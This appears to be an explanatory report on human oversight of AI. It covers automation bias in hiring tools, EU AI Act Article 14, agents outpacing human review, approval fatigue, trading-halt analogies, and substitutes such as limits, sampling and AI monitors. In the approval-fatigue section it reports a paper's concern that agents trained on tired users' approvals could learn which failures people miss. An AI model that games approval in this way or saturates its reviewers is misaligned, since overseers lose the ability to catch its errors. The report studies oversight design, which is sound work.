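The people warned about errors checked more on some measures. In the first task they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. They nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

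A warning that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could do harm in a real office. The experiment does not prove that warnings have this effect, because the participants were not recruiters and the control group's scores were already so high that there was little room to improve. People who checked more chose better applicants, but this may be because conscientious people do both.

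Earlier research in other fields is more encouraging. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. They also cite several process-control studies in which people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Training time therefore seems better spent on practice with real mistakes than on another reminder.

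Making people aware of automation bias solves only part of the problem. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias. An employer can change many of these causes itself.

### Changing how the recruiter works

The recruiter could form her own opinion before she sees the score. An early score acts as an anchor, because she then tends to notice information that fits it. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to partly counter the effect, though they like the system less. But the recruiter must then read every application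 properly, which uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save. She could instead do this for 50 randomly chosen applications in each round, which would also show the firm how often a score changes her mind.

Planted errors suit a tool that rarely fails, because they expose the recruiter to mistakes regularly. Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she caught or missed one. The EDPS recommends the idea but gives no figures for how much it helps. Spain's AI agency would keep planted errors out of live use, but a firm could make them safe by inserting invented applicants instead of changing real people's scores. It would need to remove the invented applicants before any letters go out. It would also have to vary the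 errors, or the recruiter would learn to recognise them.

Limiting the caseload is sensible, but the right limit is hard to determine. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure undermines an overseer's knowledge of the situation and, in extreme cases, her power to act. The EDPS advises organisations to allow enough time, depending on how much judgement a decision needs. Neither gives a figure for hiring, but the firm could set a limit by testing its recruiters at 30 seconds, two minutes and five minutes per application and comparing their hit and false alarm rates.

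Software can also reduce the caseload by choosing which cases a person sees. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, say 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. Restricting people's choices in this way has made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But the guarantee usually holds only on average. In 1,000 applications, a 95% guarantee allows about 50 sets without the right answer, and all 50 could be for applications from carers.

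Showing the recruiter how uncertain the tool is has produced inconsistent results, although the EDPS recommends confidence scores. A tool that has learned to mark down applicants with career gaps may give those decisions high confidence scores, which would direct her attention elsewhere. A monitor that looks for unfair outputs would be more relevant. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes one that alerts the overseer to outputs she should check, but describes its benefit for oversight as possible rather than demonstrated.

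Explanations can also backfire. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS cites, wrong treatment recommendations significantly reduced accuracy when they came with simple, limited explanations. Another experiment found that explanations could reduce overreliance, particularly when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and participants had something to gain. The firm should therefore test an explanation on its own staff before assuming it helps.

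Rotating staff has less evidence behind it. It could limit boredom and stop an overseer from getting too comfortable with one system. It could also preserve her skill, if she spends some weeks choosing applicants without the tool. The World Economic Forum piece on losing skills through lack of practice gives a reason to try this but doesn't test it. If people rotate too quickly, nobody will stay long enough to learn the tool's weaknesses.

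### A second recruiter

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how the firm combines the two opinions. Suppose two recruiters with the hit and false alarm rates from the test work separately, and their mistakes are independent. If the firm overrides the tool only when both object, they catch 18 of the 50 errors and introduce nine or ten. About 42 mistakes remain, fewer than the 50 the tool makes alone. If one objection is enough, they catch 42 errors but introduce about 180, so nearly 190 mistakes remain. A firm that mainly wants accuracy should require agreement, while one that considers missed errors much worse than wrong overrides should act on either objection.

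Requiring agreement also takes little time, because the second recruiter needs to read only the 125 applications that the first wanted to change, plus perhaps 50 others mixed in so that she can't tell which ones her colleague picked. At two minutes each, the reading takes under six hours.

Two recruiters reviewing the same case, like two people checking the same face match, are unlikely to be fully independent, and they are probably less independent if they discuss it. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which crews who decided together were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. The EDPS says that parallel review, where neither person knows the other's decision, reduces the influence of the first judgement.

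### Protecting people who override

None of these measures helps if the recruiter expects trouble for disagreeing with the tool. A firm can deter her unintentionally, for example by requiring a written report only when she overrides it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who doubt they can explain an override well may then accept the output. The firm could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing takes as much effort as objecting.

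The firm should also decide in advance what happens when an override turns out badly. If a recruiter invites a candidate whom the tool ranked 800th, the candidate interviews poorly, and her manager brings it up at her annual appraisal, the whole team will learn to follow the scores. The EDPS advises organisations to investigate the alerts, procedures and tools behind a failure instead of blaming the person closest to it. This does not excuse deliberate neglect, but an overseer who can admit a mistake gives the firm information that it would otherwise have to find through testing.

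### Laux's case for distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He takes from democratic theory the idea that institutions earn trust by preparing for untrustworthy people. For example, citizens can trust a government more readily if courts, elections and auditors can correct it. Laux proposes six principles for applying this idea to the oversight of AI.

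A public hospital that uses a tool to rank job applicants might apply these principles as follows. The hospital publishes a report that justifies using the tool (justification). The tool's auditors serve limited terms so that they don't grow close to the provider (periodic mandates). Several people decide together whether to correct or suspend the tool (collective decisions). Each body has a narrow task, so the panel that checks the tool does not also buy it (limited competence). A rejected nurse can take the hospital to court (accountability). The hospital discloses how its oversight works and how its overseers performed in tests (transparency).

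The justification report is close to what Green proposed, but Laux also asks who will monitor the overseers after an organisation has adopted the tool. This is useful because recruiters, for example, may pass a test and then become overworked months later.

The EDPS warns that the scheme may fail if an organisation's norms are biased. If all five members of a panel regard a career gap as a lack of commitment, they are little better than one member alone. Dividing the work among several bodies can also make it unclear who is responsible, as happened among the officials behind Robodebt. Laux describes his principles as scaffolding for local arrangements and does not promise that they would make AI free of risk.

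### What an auditor needs to see

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks that an assessor could make under Article 14, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that such checklists may fall short, because an auditor can quickly confirm that an overseer is trained and that a stop button exists without learning whether the oversight reduces risk. They also warn that a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight, so before it runs a test, it should write down the hit and false alarm rates it expects.

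To judge the recruiter's work rather than her job description, an auditor would need records like these.

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The tool's output, the recruiter's decision and the time she took | How often she disagrees, and whether she had time to read the file |
| Her own opinion before she saw the score, for a sample | Whether the score changes her mind |
| Test results and the targets the firm set beforehand | Her hit and false alarm rates, for each kind of error |
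| Normal caseloads and working hours | Whether the test resembled an ordinary day |
| What managers did after she overrode the tool | Whether she really has the authority to disagree |
| Applicants' complaints and the results of later reviews | Which errors the tests left out |
| Totals for different groups of applicants | Patterns that no single application reveals |
| Changes to the tool, the screen or the staff | Whether an old test result still applies |

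The recruiter can do little alone about the group totals. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. If the totals show that carers always score badly, the provider has to repair the tool, and the auditor should ask for evidence that somebody told the provider.

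Such detailed records also put the recruiter herself under surveillance. If her employer uses them to rank staff, she has a reason to do whatever looks best in the records. It would be better to report results for the whole team, use individual results for training, and limit who can see them.

### Does all this cost more than the automation saves?

Suppose a recruiter needs five minutes to judge an application without the tool, or about 83 hours for 1,000. Reviewing the tool's output takes 33 hours, so the firm saves 50. A second recruiter takes another six hours and the short test takes five, so the firm still saves 39 hours. The firm would also have to prepare the test, but not for every round.

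Testing seems harder to justify for small firms. Langer, Lazar and Baum say that a proper test needs people with training in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. They suggest combining checklists with testing, for instance by starting with a checklist and testing only where its results are unclear. Providers could also prepare invented applications once and supply them to every customer, though each employer would still have to test its own staff.

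Leaving out these measures may not save money either. The recruiter in the worked example spends 33 hours on a review that more than doubles the number of mistakes, and without a test nobody would know. If the firm knew, it could improve the review, or have her spend the time on applications with career gaps and on people who ask for a second look. It might also find that repairing the tool costs less than checking it. The EDPS warns against using human oversight to make up for a defective system.

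In some cases the objection will be right, and proper oversight will cost more than the tool saves. That is a reason not to buy the tool, since using it with cheaper oversight would leave applicants to suffer from its mistakes. A firm with 60 applicants could read every application in five hours, about as long as the short test alone would take.

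## What happens when systems act faster than people can review them?

A firm with 60 applicants can have a person read everything, but a firm whose AI agent takes hundreds of actions an hour may be unable to, however well it designs the overseer's job. The agent may take more actions than people have time to check, or an action may do harm before anybody can read it and respond. These two problems need different responses. Extra reviewers help with the volume of actions, if the firm can afford them, but not with harm that happens too quickly for anyone to respond.

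### More actions than anyone can check

Suppose the recruiter now supervises an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants and books interviews. It takes 200 actions an hour, and she needs 30 seconds to review each one. Every hour of the agent's work therefore creates 100 minutes of review, so she can check at most 60% of what it does. The general formula for each reviewer's workload is:

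(actions per hour × review time per action) ÷ number of reviewers

If the answer is more than 60 minutes, some actions must wait or go unreviewed.

| Actions per hour | Review time | Reviewers | Work per reviewer, per hour | Most they can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 seconds | 1 | 100 minutes | 60% |
| 200 | 30 seconds | 2 | 50 minutes | 100% |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 1 | 60 minutes | 100% |
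| 2,000 | 30 seconds | 2 | 500 minutes | 12% |

If the agent has to wait for the recruiter's approval, it slows to 120 actions an hour, but nothing takes effect unchecked. If it carries on unless she objects, 80 actions an hour go unchecked, or 640 in an eight-hour day. Reading those afterwards would take her another five hours and 20 minutes.

The formula is also optimistic, because it leaves out reviewers' breaks and uneven arrival of actions. Two reviewers with 50 minutes of work each, and apparently time to spare, will fall behind if the agent takes 100 of its 200 actions in one five-minute burst, because they need 25 minutes to review those 100.

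Hiring more reviewers can cost more than running the agent. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand and covers one kind of agent, but it suggests why few firms would hire ten times as many reviewers to handle ten times as many actions.

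Having the recruiter read faster is cheaper. At 18 seconds each, she reviews every action, and the firm records the review as complete, even though she now spends little more than half as long on each one as before.

### Harm before anyone can respond

To stop a harmful action, a person has to notice it, understand it and intervene. In Tempe, Uber's software alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before the collision. A second operator relying on the same alert would have had no more time to react.

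When a system repeats a mistake, the number of people it harms depends on how fast it acts and how long someone takes to stop it. If a hiring agent sends 40 wrongful rejections a minute and a recruiter takes five minutes to notice and stop it, 200 applicants will have been wrongly rejected.

Financial firms faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a broker lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. Knight's software kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the 212 small customer orders it was handling. It made over 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second.

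The cause was an incomplete software update. Knight had installed new code on its order router over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest.

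Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that pointed to it, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool depended entirely on people to spot problems. It raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the position was coming from.

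Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

Forty-five minutes is much longer than 0.2 seconds, and someone with a tested way to stop the router could have prevented much of the loss. More people watching the same screen would probably have made little difference, because they would have seen the same unexplained total. Even if someone had stopped the router after one minute, it would already have made almost 90,000 trades at the average rate.

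In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, people had even less time. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which brings together the official findings of the US futures and securities regulators, describes how an automated program sold some 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $1.9 billion, in about 13 minutes while prices fell rapidly. By 2:45 p.m., buyers' outstanding orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic mechanism at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, barely enough time for a person to read an alert, and prices steadied.

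### Approval fatigue

Even reviewers who have time to check every action may pay less attention after many requests for approval, a decline known as approval fatigue. It is familiar to programmers who use coding agents, some of which ask for permission at each step. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of such requests, in a discussion of research by the AI company Anthropic. This rate does not prove inattention, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Stronger evidence would be that people spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones.

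Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is more than tiredness and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to finish her own task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, accurate and in line with the plan. The agent produces reasoning, tool settings and intermediate results faster than she can read them, and she may be unable to find out something as basic as why it changed its plan.

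People handle routine requests quickly and by habit, and they find it hard to switch to careful analysis mid-task. They also get less practice at the work, which may weaken the skill they need to check it, though the medical evidence is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare case that requires her to step in.

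They add that poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. A tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and confident, and if the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right. An agent might learn which failures people tend not to look for.

In reply to objections, Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is harder than adapting to search engines, because a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They say better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because these still depend on the attention that long sessions wear down. They also say that nobody has shown that better-trained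 agents will make oversight unnecessary, and that training agents on the approvals of tired users could make it more necessary.

This is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots and programmers' own accounts. That evidence is good support for the claim that attention suffers when people approve one request after another, but weaker support for lasting damage to their abilities. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the feedback loop "potential". They may also be too quick to dismiss adaptation, because users of coding agents have already changed how they supervise those agents.

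### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

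Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms) to watching and stepping in (a switch).

The study supports the claim that many people stop approving each step individually as they gain experience, and that this need not mean they have stopped paying attention. It does not show that they catch the agent's mistakes. About a third of the interruptions Anthropic sampled supplied missing technical context or corrections. If that share holds for experienced users, they stepped in for this reason in about 3% of turns, but Anthropic did not count the turns in which they should have done so. The people who interrupt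 may not be the ones who approve everything automatically. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

Anthropic also studied actions taken through its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The true shares may be lower, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

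An agent can reduce how much people have to review by asking for help, which lets them concentrate on its questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent asks only when it detects that something is unclear, so users still have to find the mistakes it makes with confidence.

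Programmers can also run code to see whether it works before they release it, but the recruiter has no such test for a rejection letter. Anthropic warns that its findings on Claude Code may not carry over to other fields.

Based on this evidence, Anthropic argues that the law should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from not having this requirement, but its argument is good, because mandatory approval would produce the stream of requests that leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic wants regulators to focus instead on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. This would need a separate test, because counting interruptions does not measure it.

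### Twice as much code, less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before the author merges it into the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

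| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 89 of every 100 changes in the earlier period and about 211 of the corresponding 310 later, so the number left unreviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

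Despite this, the rate at which developers merged changes fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. He and colleagues explain why these figures can't establish that the lost human review had achieved little. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers become more lenient, because they decide what to merge. Reversals are more informative, since bad code that slips through should lead to more of them. But their share can stay low because the total number of changes is growing, and it doesn't count defects that nobody reversed, outages, or code that will be hard to maintain.

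He and colleagues therefore treat the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of what people missed, but the study did not test this. It does show that a company with generous budgets and a strong interest in working code did not expand human review in line with output. The researchers cannot attribute the whole doubling to AI, and their main estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output by about 46%.

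The people who still reviewed code scrutinised AI's work. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than the same developers' other changes of similar size, and drew about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that changes from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than changes written by people. However, developers merged the agents' changes faster.

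Other studies found less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged AI-assisted changes in the open-source projects it examined received no review or comment from anyone other than the person who made them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers at 224 organisations that develop AI wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, including on changes with no sign of AI use. For people who run many agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by a colleague fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

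These results are compatible, because a long change can attract more comments in total but fewer per line. An average per change doesn't show how many changes nobody looked at. A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers are keeping up should therefore count the unreviewed actions and measure how carefully people review the rest.

### When agents deal with each other

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Oversight is saturated when people have as much to review as they can handle and anything more passes unseen. One agent can saturate a reviewer, but a group can do it much faster, because the reviewer has to follow the agents' exchanges as well as their separate actions. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950.

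Suppose a hospital's agent offers interview times to nurses, who have agents of their own. Each time a better slot appears, a nurse's agent takes it and gives up the old one, which the hospital's agent then offers to everybody else. The agents could exchange thousands of messages in a few minutes, and a person reading any one of them would see a polite request to change an appointment. The fault is visible only in the pattern of messages, just as the ranking tool's bias against carers couldn't be seen in a single score. Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents may become hard for people to understand, which would lengthen the review time in the formula.

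The hospital could stop all the agents if it ran them all, but it can stop only its own, and the nurses' agents will go on sending requests. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. In each successive setting, an organisation controls less of what its overseer would need to stop. Their report is a framework for thinking about such risks and does not establish how common saturation is.

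Even a complete record of what the agents did may be too long to read afterwards. If a group of agents exchanged 70,000 messages, one person spending 30 seconds on each would need more than 580 hours to read them.

### Does the AI Act fit AI agents?

Most AI agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that they are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, would cover an agent that a provider sells for recruiting staff, but usually not one for writing code.

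Where Article 14 applies, the overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". The situation is easy to identify for a ranking tool that gives each applicant a score, but harder to identify for an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. An overseer could have reversed any one discount without noticing that Claude was bad at running a shop.

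In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Article 14 depends on a person being able to understand what a system is doing and to halt or reverse it. But an agent may place orders or make payments that nobody can undo, and there may be no "safe state" in which to stop halfway through such a task. They also object that Article 14 relies on human attention, when controlling agents requires technical means such as automated logging and software that detects unusual behaviour. This criticism is a little harsh, since another article of the Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs.

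Others may find the existing text flexible enough. Article 14(3) requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system, and the Act makes people confirm each result only for face matches and similar identification. The recruiter must be able to override any action she chooses, but that does not require her to review them all. The draft European standard also has a heading for cases in which nobody can intervene in real time, which suggests that such cases are expected.

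This reading works well for the volume limit. A recruiter who checks 60% of an agent's actions, and can still reverse the other 40% when she finds a problem, may well satisfy Article 14. But if an action takes effect before she can respond and nobody can undo it, she cannot override it, whatever share of the actions she reviews. "Commensurate" may also require stronger oversight of a more autonomous system, in which case the provider would have to slow the agent down or restrict what it can do.

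Article 14 requires an override only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that it doesn't require one where a system has to act within milliseconds. A court might accept that argument for a machine that must brake to avoid an accident. It should be more sceptical about a hiring agent, because applicants gain nothing from being rejected within a second.

The two views are closer than the titles of the critical papers suggest. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the European standards to explain how providers of high-risk agents can meet their oversight duties, which assumes that the existing wording can work. The longer article with Kolt goes further and concludes that policymakers will have to change their approach. Neither position helps a provider that is designing a hiring agent now and has to decide for itself what "commensurate" means. An authority may not object to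 the provider's interpretation until the agent has written to thousands of applicants.

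## What can take the place of reviewing each action?

A recruiter who cannot review every action an AI agent takes can still decide what it may do, how fast it may act and what should stop it. She and her managers make most of these decisions before the agent starts or after it has acted, so they don't have to keep up with it. The table shows seven ways to oversee an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants and books interviews.

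| Substitute | What people decide, and when | What runs automatically | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Before use, which tools and data the agent gets | Software blocks everything else | Permitted actions do harm in combination |
| Approval for costly or irreversible actions | Before use, which actions need approval; during use, whether to approve them | All other actions | Somebody classed a harmful action as harmless |
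| Limits on speed and spending | Before use, the most it may do in an hour or a day | Software holds or rejects the excess | The limit is too high, or some actions bypass it |
| Automatic halt | Before use, what triggers it; afterwards, when to restart | The halt | The harm doesn't set off the trigger |
| Reversal | After the action, what to undo | The action and a record of it | Nobody notices, or nobody can undo it |
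| Checks on a sample | After the action, whether each sampled action was right | Every action, and the random selection | A rare disaster falls outside the sample |
| AI monitor | Before use, what it should block and how to test it | The monitor checks every action | The monitor misses a mistake and nobody else looks |

### Authority limited in advance

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforcing those limits in software rather than in the agent's instructions. For example, a hiring agent with no access to the rejection function cannot reject anyone, whereas one that is only instructed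 not to may still do so if it misreads the instruction or an applicant has hidden a contrary one in her CV.

IMDA adds that a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than she has herself. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person or department, so that the records show which agent acted and for whom.

One of its case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, caps on expense claims and a limit on total transfers. She makes one decision a month instead of one per payment. But the limit on total transfers alone would not stop the agent from paying the wrong employee, so the company also needs checks on individual payments.

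People find it hard to set limits for situations they haven't foreseen. In The Business Times, the MongoDB executive recalls asking a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's authority on the spot when circumstances changed. The banker called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. Reid and colleagues also point out that interactions between different organisations' agents can lead to failures that no single organisation's controls cover.

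### Approval for costly or irreversible actions

Dayos, a software company that IMDA also describes, uses an agent to handle its staff's requests for IT help. Before introducing the agent, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the probable fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

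Reviewing an agent's plan instead of each action leaves people fewer requests to review, and they may review them better. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single step. This may be because the plans are wrong more often. Still, a user who sees one plan has a better chance of thinking about it than one who sees 100 separate commands.

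The approach works less well for hiring. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, and much of a hiring agent's work is writing to people. If the recruiter must approve every letter, she will again be reviewing nearly every action. The firm could instead hold letters overnight so that they can still be cancelled. It could also have her approve the shortlist as a whole, as customers of the recruitment software company X0PA do in IMDA's case studies. She would then make one important decision, but she could still miss a pattern in the applications left off the list.

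### Limits and halts in trading

Stock markets have used automatic limits for years because traders cannot check orders that computers send in milliseconds. The 2010 US market access rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. According to the SEC's summary, a broker's controls must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, and reject any single order whose price or size is outside set limits. People set these limits, and software applies them before an order reaches the market.

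The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer therefore cannot raise its own limit. The rule also requires that surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately, so people still monitor the trades that pass the controls.

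The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in 2012, but Knight had not connected its $2 million account limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC fined it $12 million. Brokers still make related mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings by the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, left some order types out of their price controls, or let an exchange choose the limits for them.

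A similar limit would help the hiring firm. If a faulty agent could send only two rejections a minute and a recruiter took five minutes to stop it, it would send ten wrongful letters instead of 200. The agent would need almost eight hours to send 950 rejections, but few applicants would mind waiting until the afternoon.

Exchanges can also halt the whole market. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and gave people time to read the news and reconsider their orders.

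A trigger for stopping activity can be set too high or too low. The market-wide halts did not operate during the flash crash of 2010 because the market fell by less than the 10% threshold then in force. In January 2016 China introduced halts at 5% and 7%, which stopped trading for the day twice in the first week. Investors appeared to be rushing to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the scheme within days. An agent could cause a similar problem if other firms' agents learned to act just before it stopped.

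EU law requires that people be able to stop algorithmic trading themselves. Under Article 12 of the EU's 2017 regulation for firms that use trading algorithms, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. Knight's staff had no ready way to cancel all their orders at once or trace where they came from.

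The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, considers this power essential where an algorithm is not behaving as expected, though a firm does not need a single button that cancels everything. Trading venues provide a second way to stop. The copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* published by the FCA, the British regulator, requires them to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so. The operator of an email service or payment system that an agent uses could offer the same help.

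Cancelling orders prevents future trades but does not undo completed ones. If Knight had cancelled its open orders after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

### Undoing the harm

After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Investors who had sold shares for a few cents got them back. Knight fared much worse, because the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. The other trades were at prices closer to normal, and the people on the other side had done nothing wrong.

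Reversal is easiest where a mistake is obvious and nobody has yet relied on the result. A recruiter can move an interview that her AI agent booked for the wrong day. She can reinstate a rejected applicant while the post is open, but not after somebody else has started the job. Even while a mistake can still be reversed, she needs a record of what the agent did and a reason to check it. An organisation that counts on reversal should test it beforehand, for example by measuring how long it takes to find and correct 400 wrongful letters.

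### What can a sample tell?

Suppose the agent takes 30,000 actions in a month and the recruiter checks 300, picked at random. She spends 30 seconds on each, or two and a half hours in total, and finds no faults.

This does not show that the agent made none. If 1% of its actions were faulty, the chance that all 300 in the sample would be sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. A higher fault rate would make a clean sample less likely still. Statisticians therefore say that the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%. A quick way to work it out, when a sample contains no faults, is:

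upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of actions checked

One per cent of 30,000 is 300, so about 300 faulty actions may remain even though she found none. A larger sample lowers this number but takes more time.

| Actions checked, with no faults found | Time at 30 seconds each | Upper bound on fault rate | Faults that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 hours | 1% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 0.3% | 90 |
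| 3,000 | 25 hours | 0.1% | 30 |

The calculation assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only 60% of them, as she did in the earlier test of her work on the ranking tool, the number of possible faults rises from 300 to about 500.

A sample with no faults is also much weaker evidence about a small group. If 1,500 of the 30,000 actions concern people who took time off to care for relatives, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Finding no faults in 15 actions is compatible with a fault rate of up to 18% for that group. The recruiter should take a separate sample of actions affecting carers, and of any other group she has reason to worry about.

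Sampling estimates how often things go wrong, but it does not stop a rare disaster. Suppose the agent emails every applicant's medical information to a public mailing list once in the month. The sample has a 1% chance of including that email, and even then the recruiter would read it only after it had gone out. At Dayos, a reviewer checks a selection of the agent's unsupervised actions every two weeks, and the agent acts unsupervised only where the company can reverse what it does.

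### Who checks the monitor?

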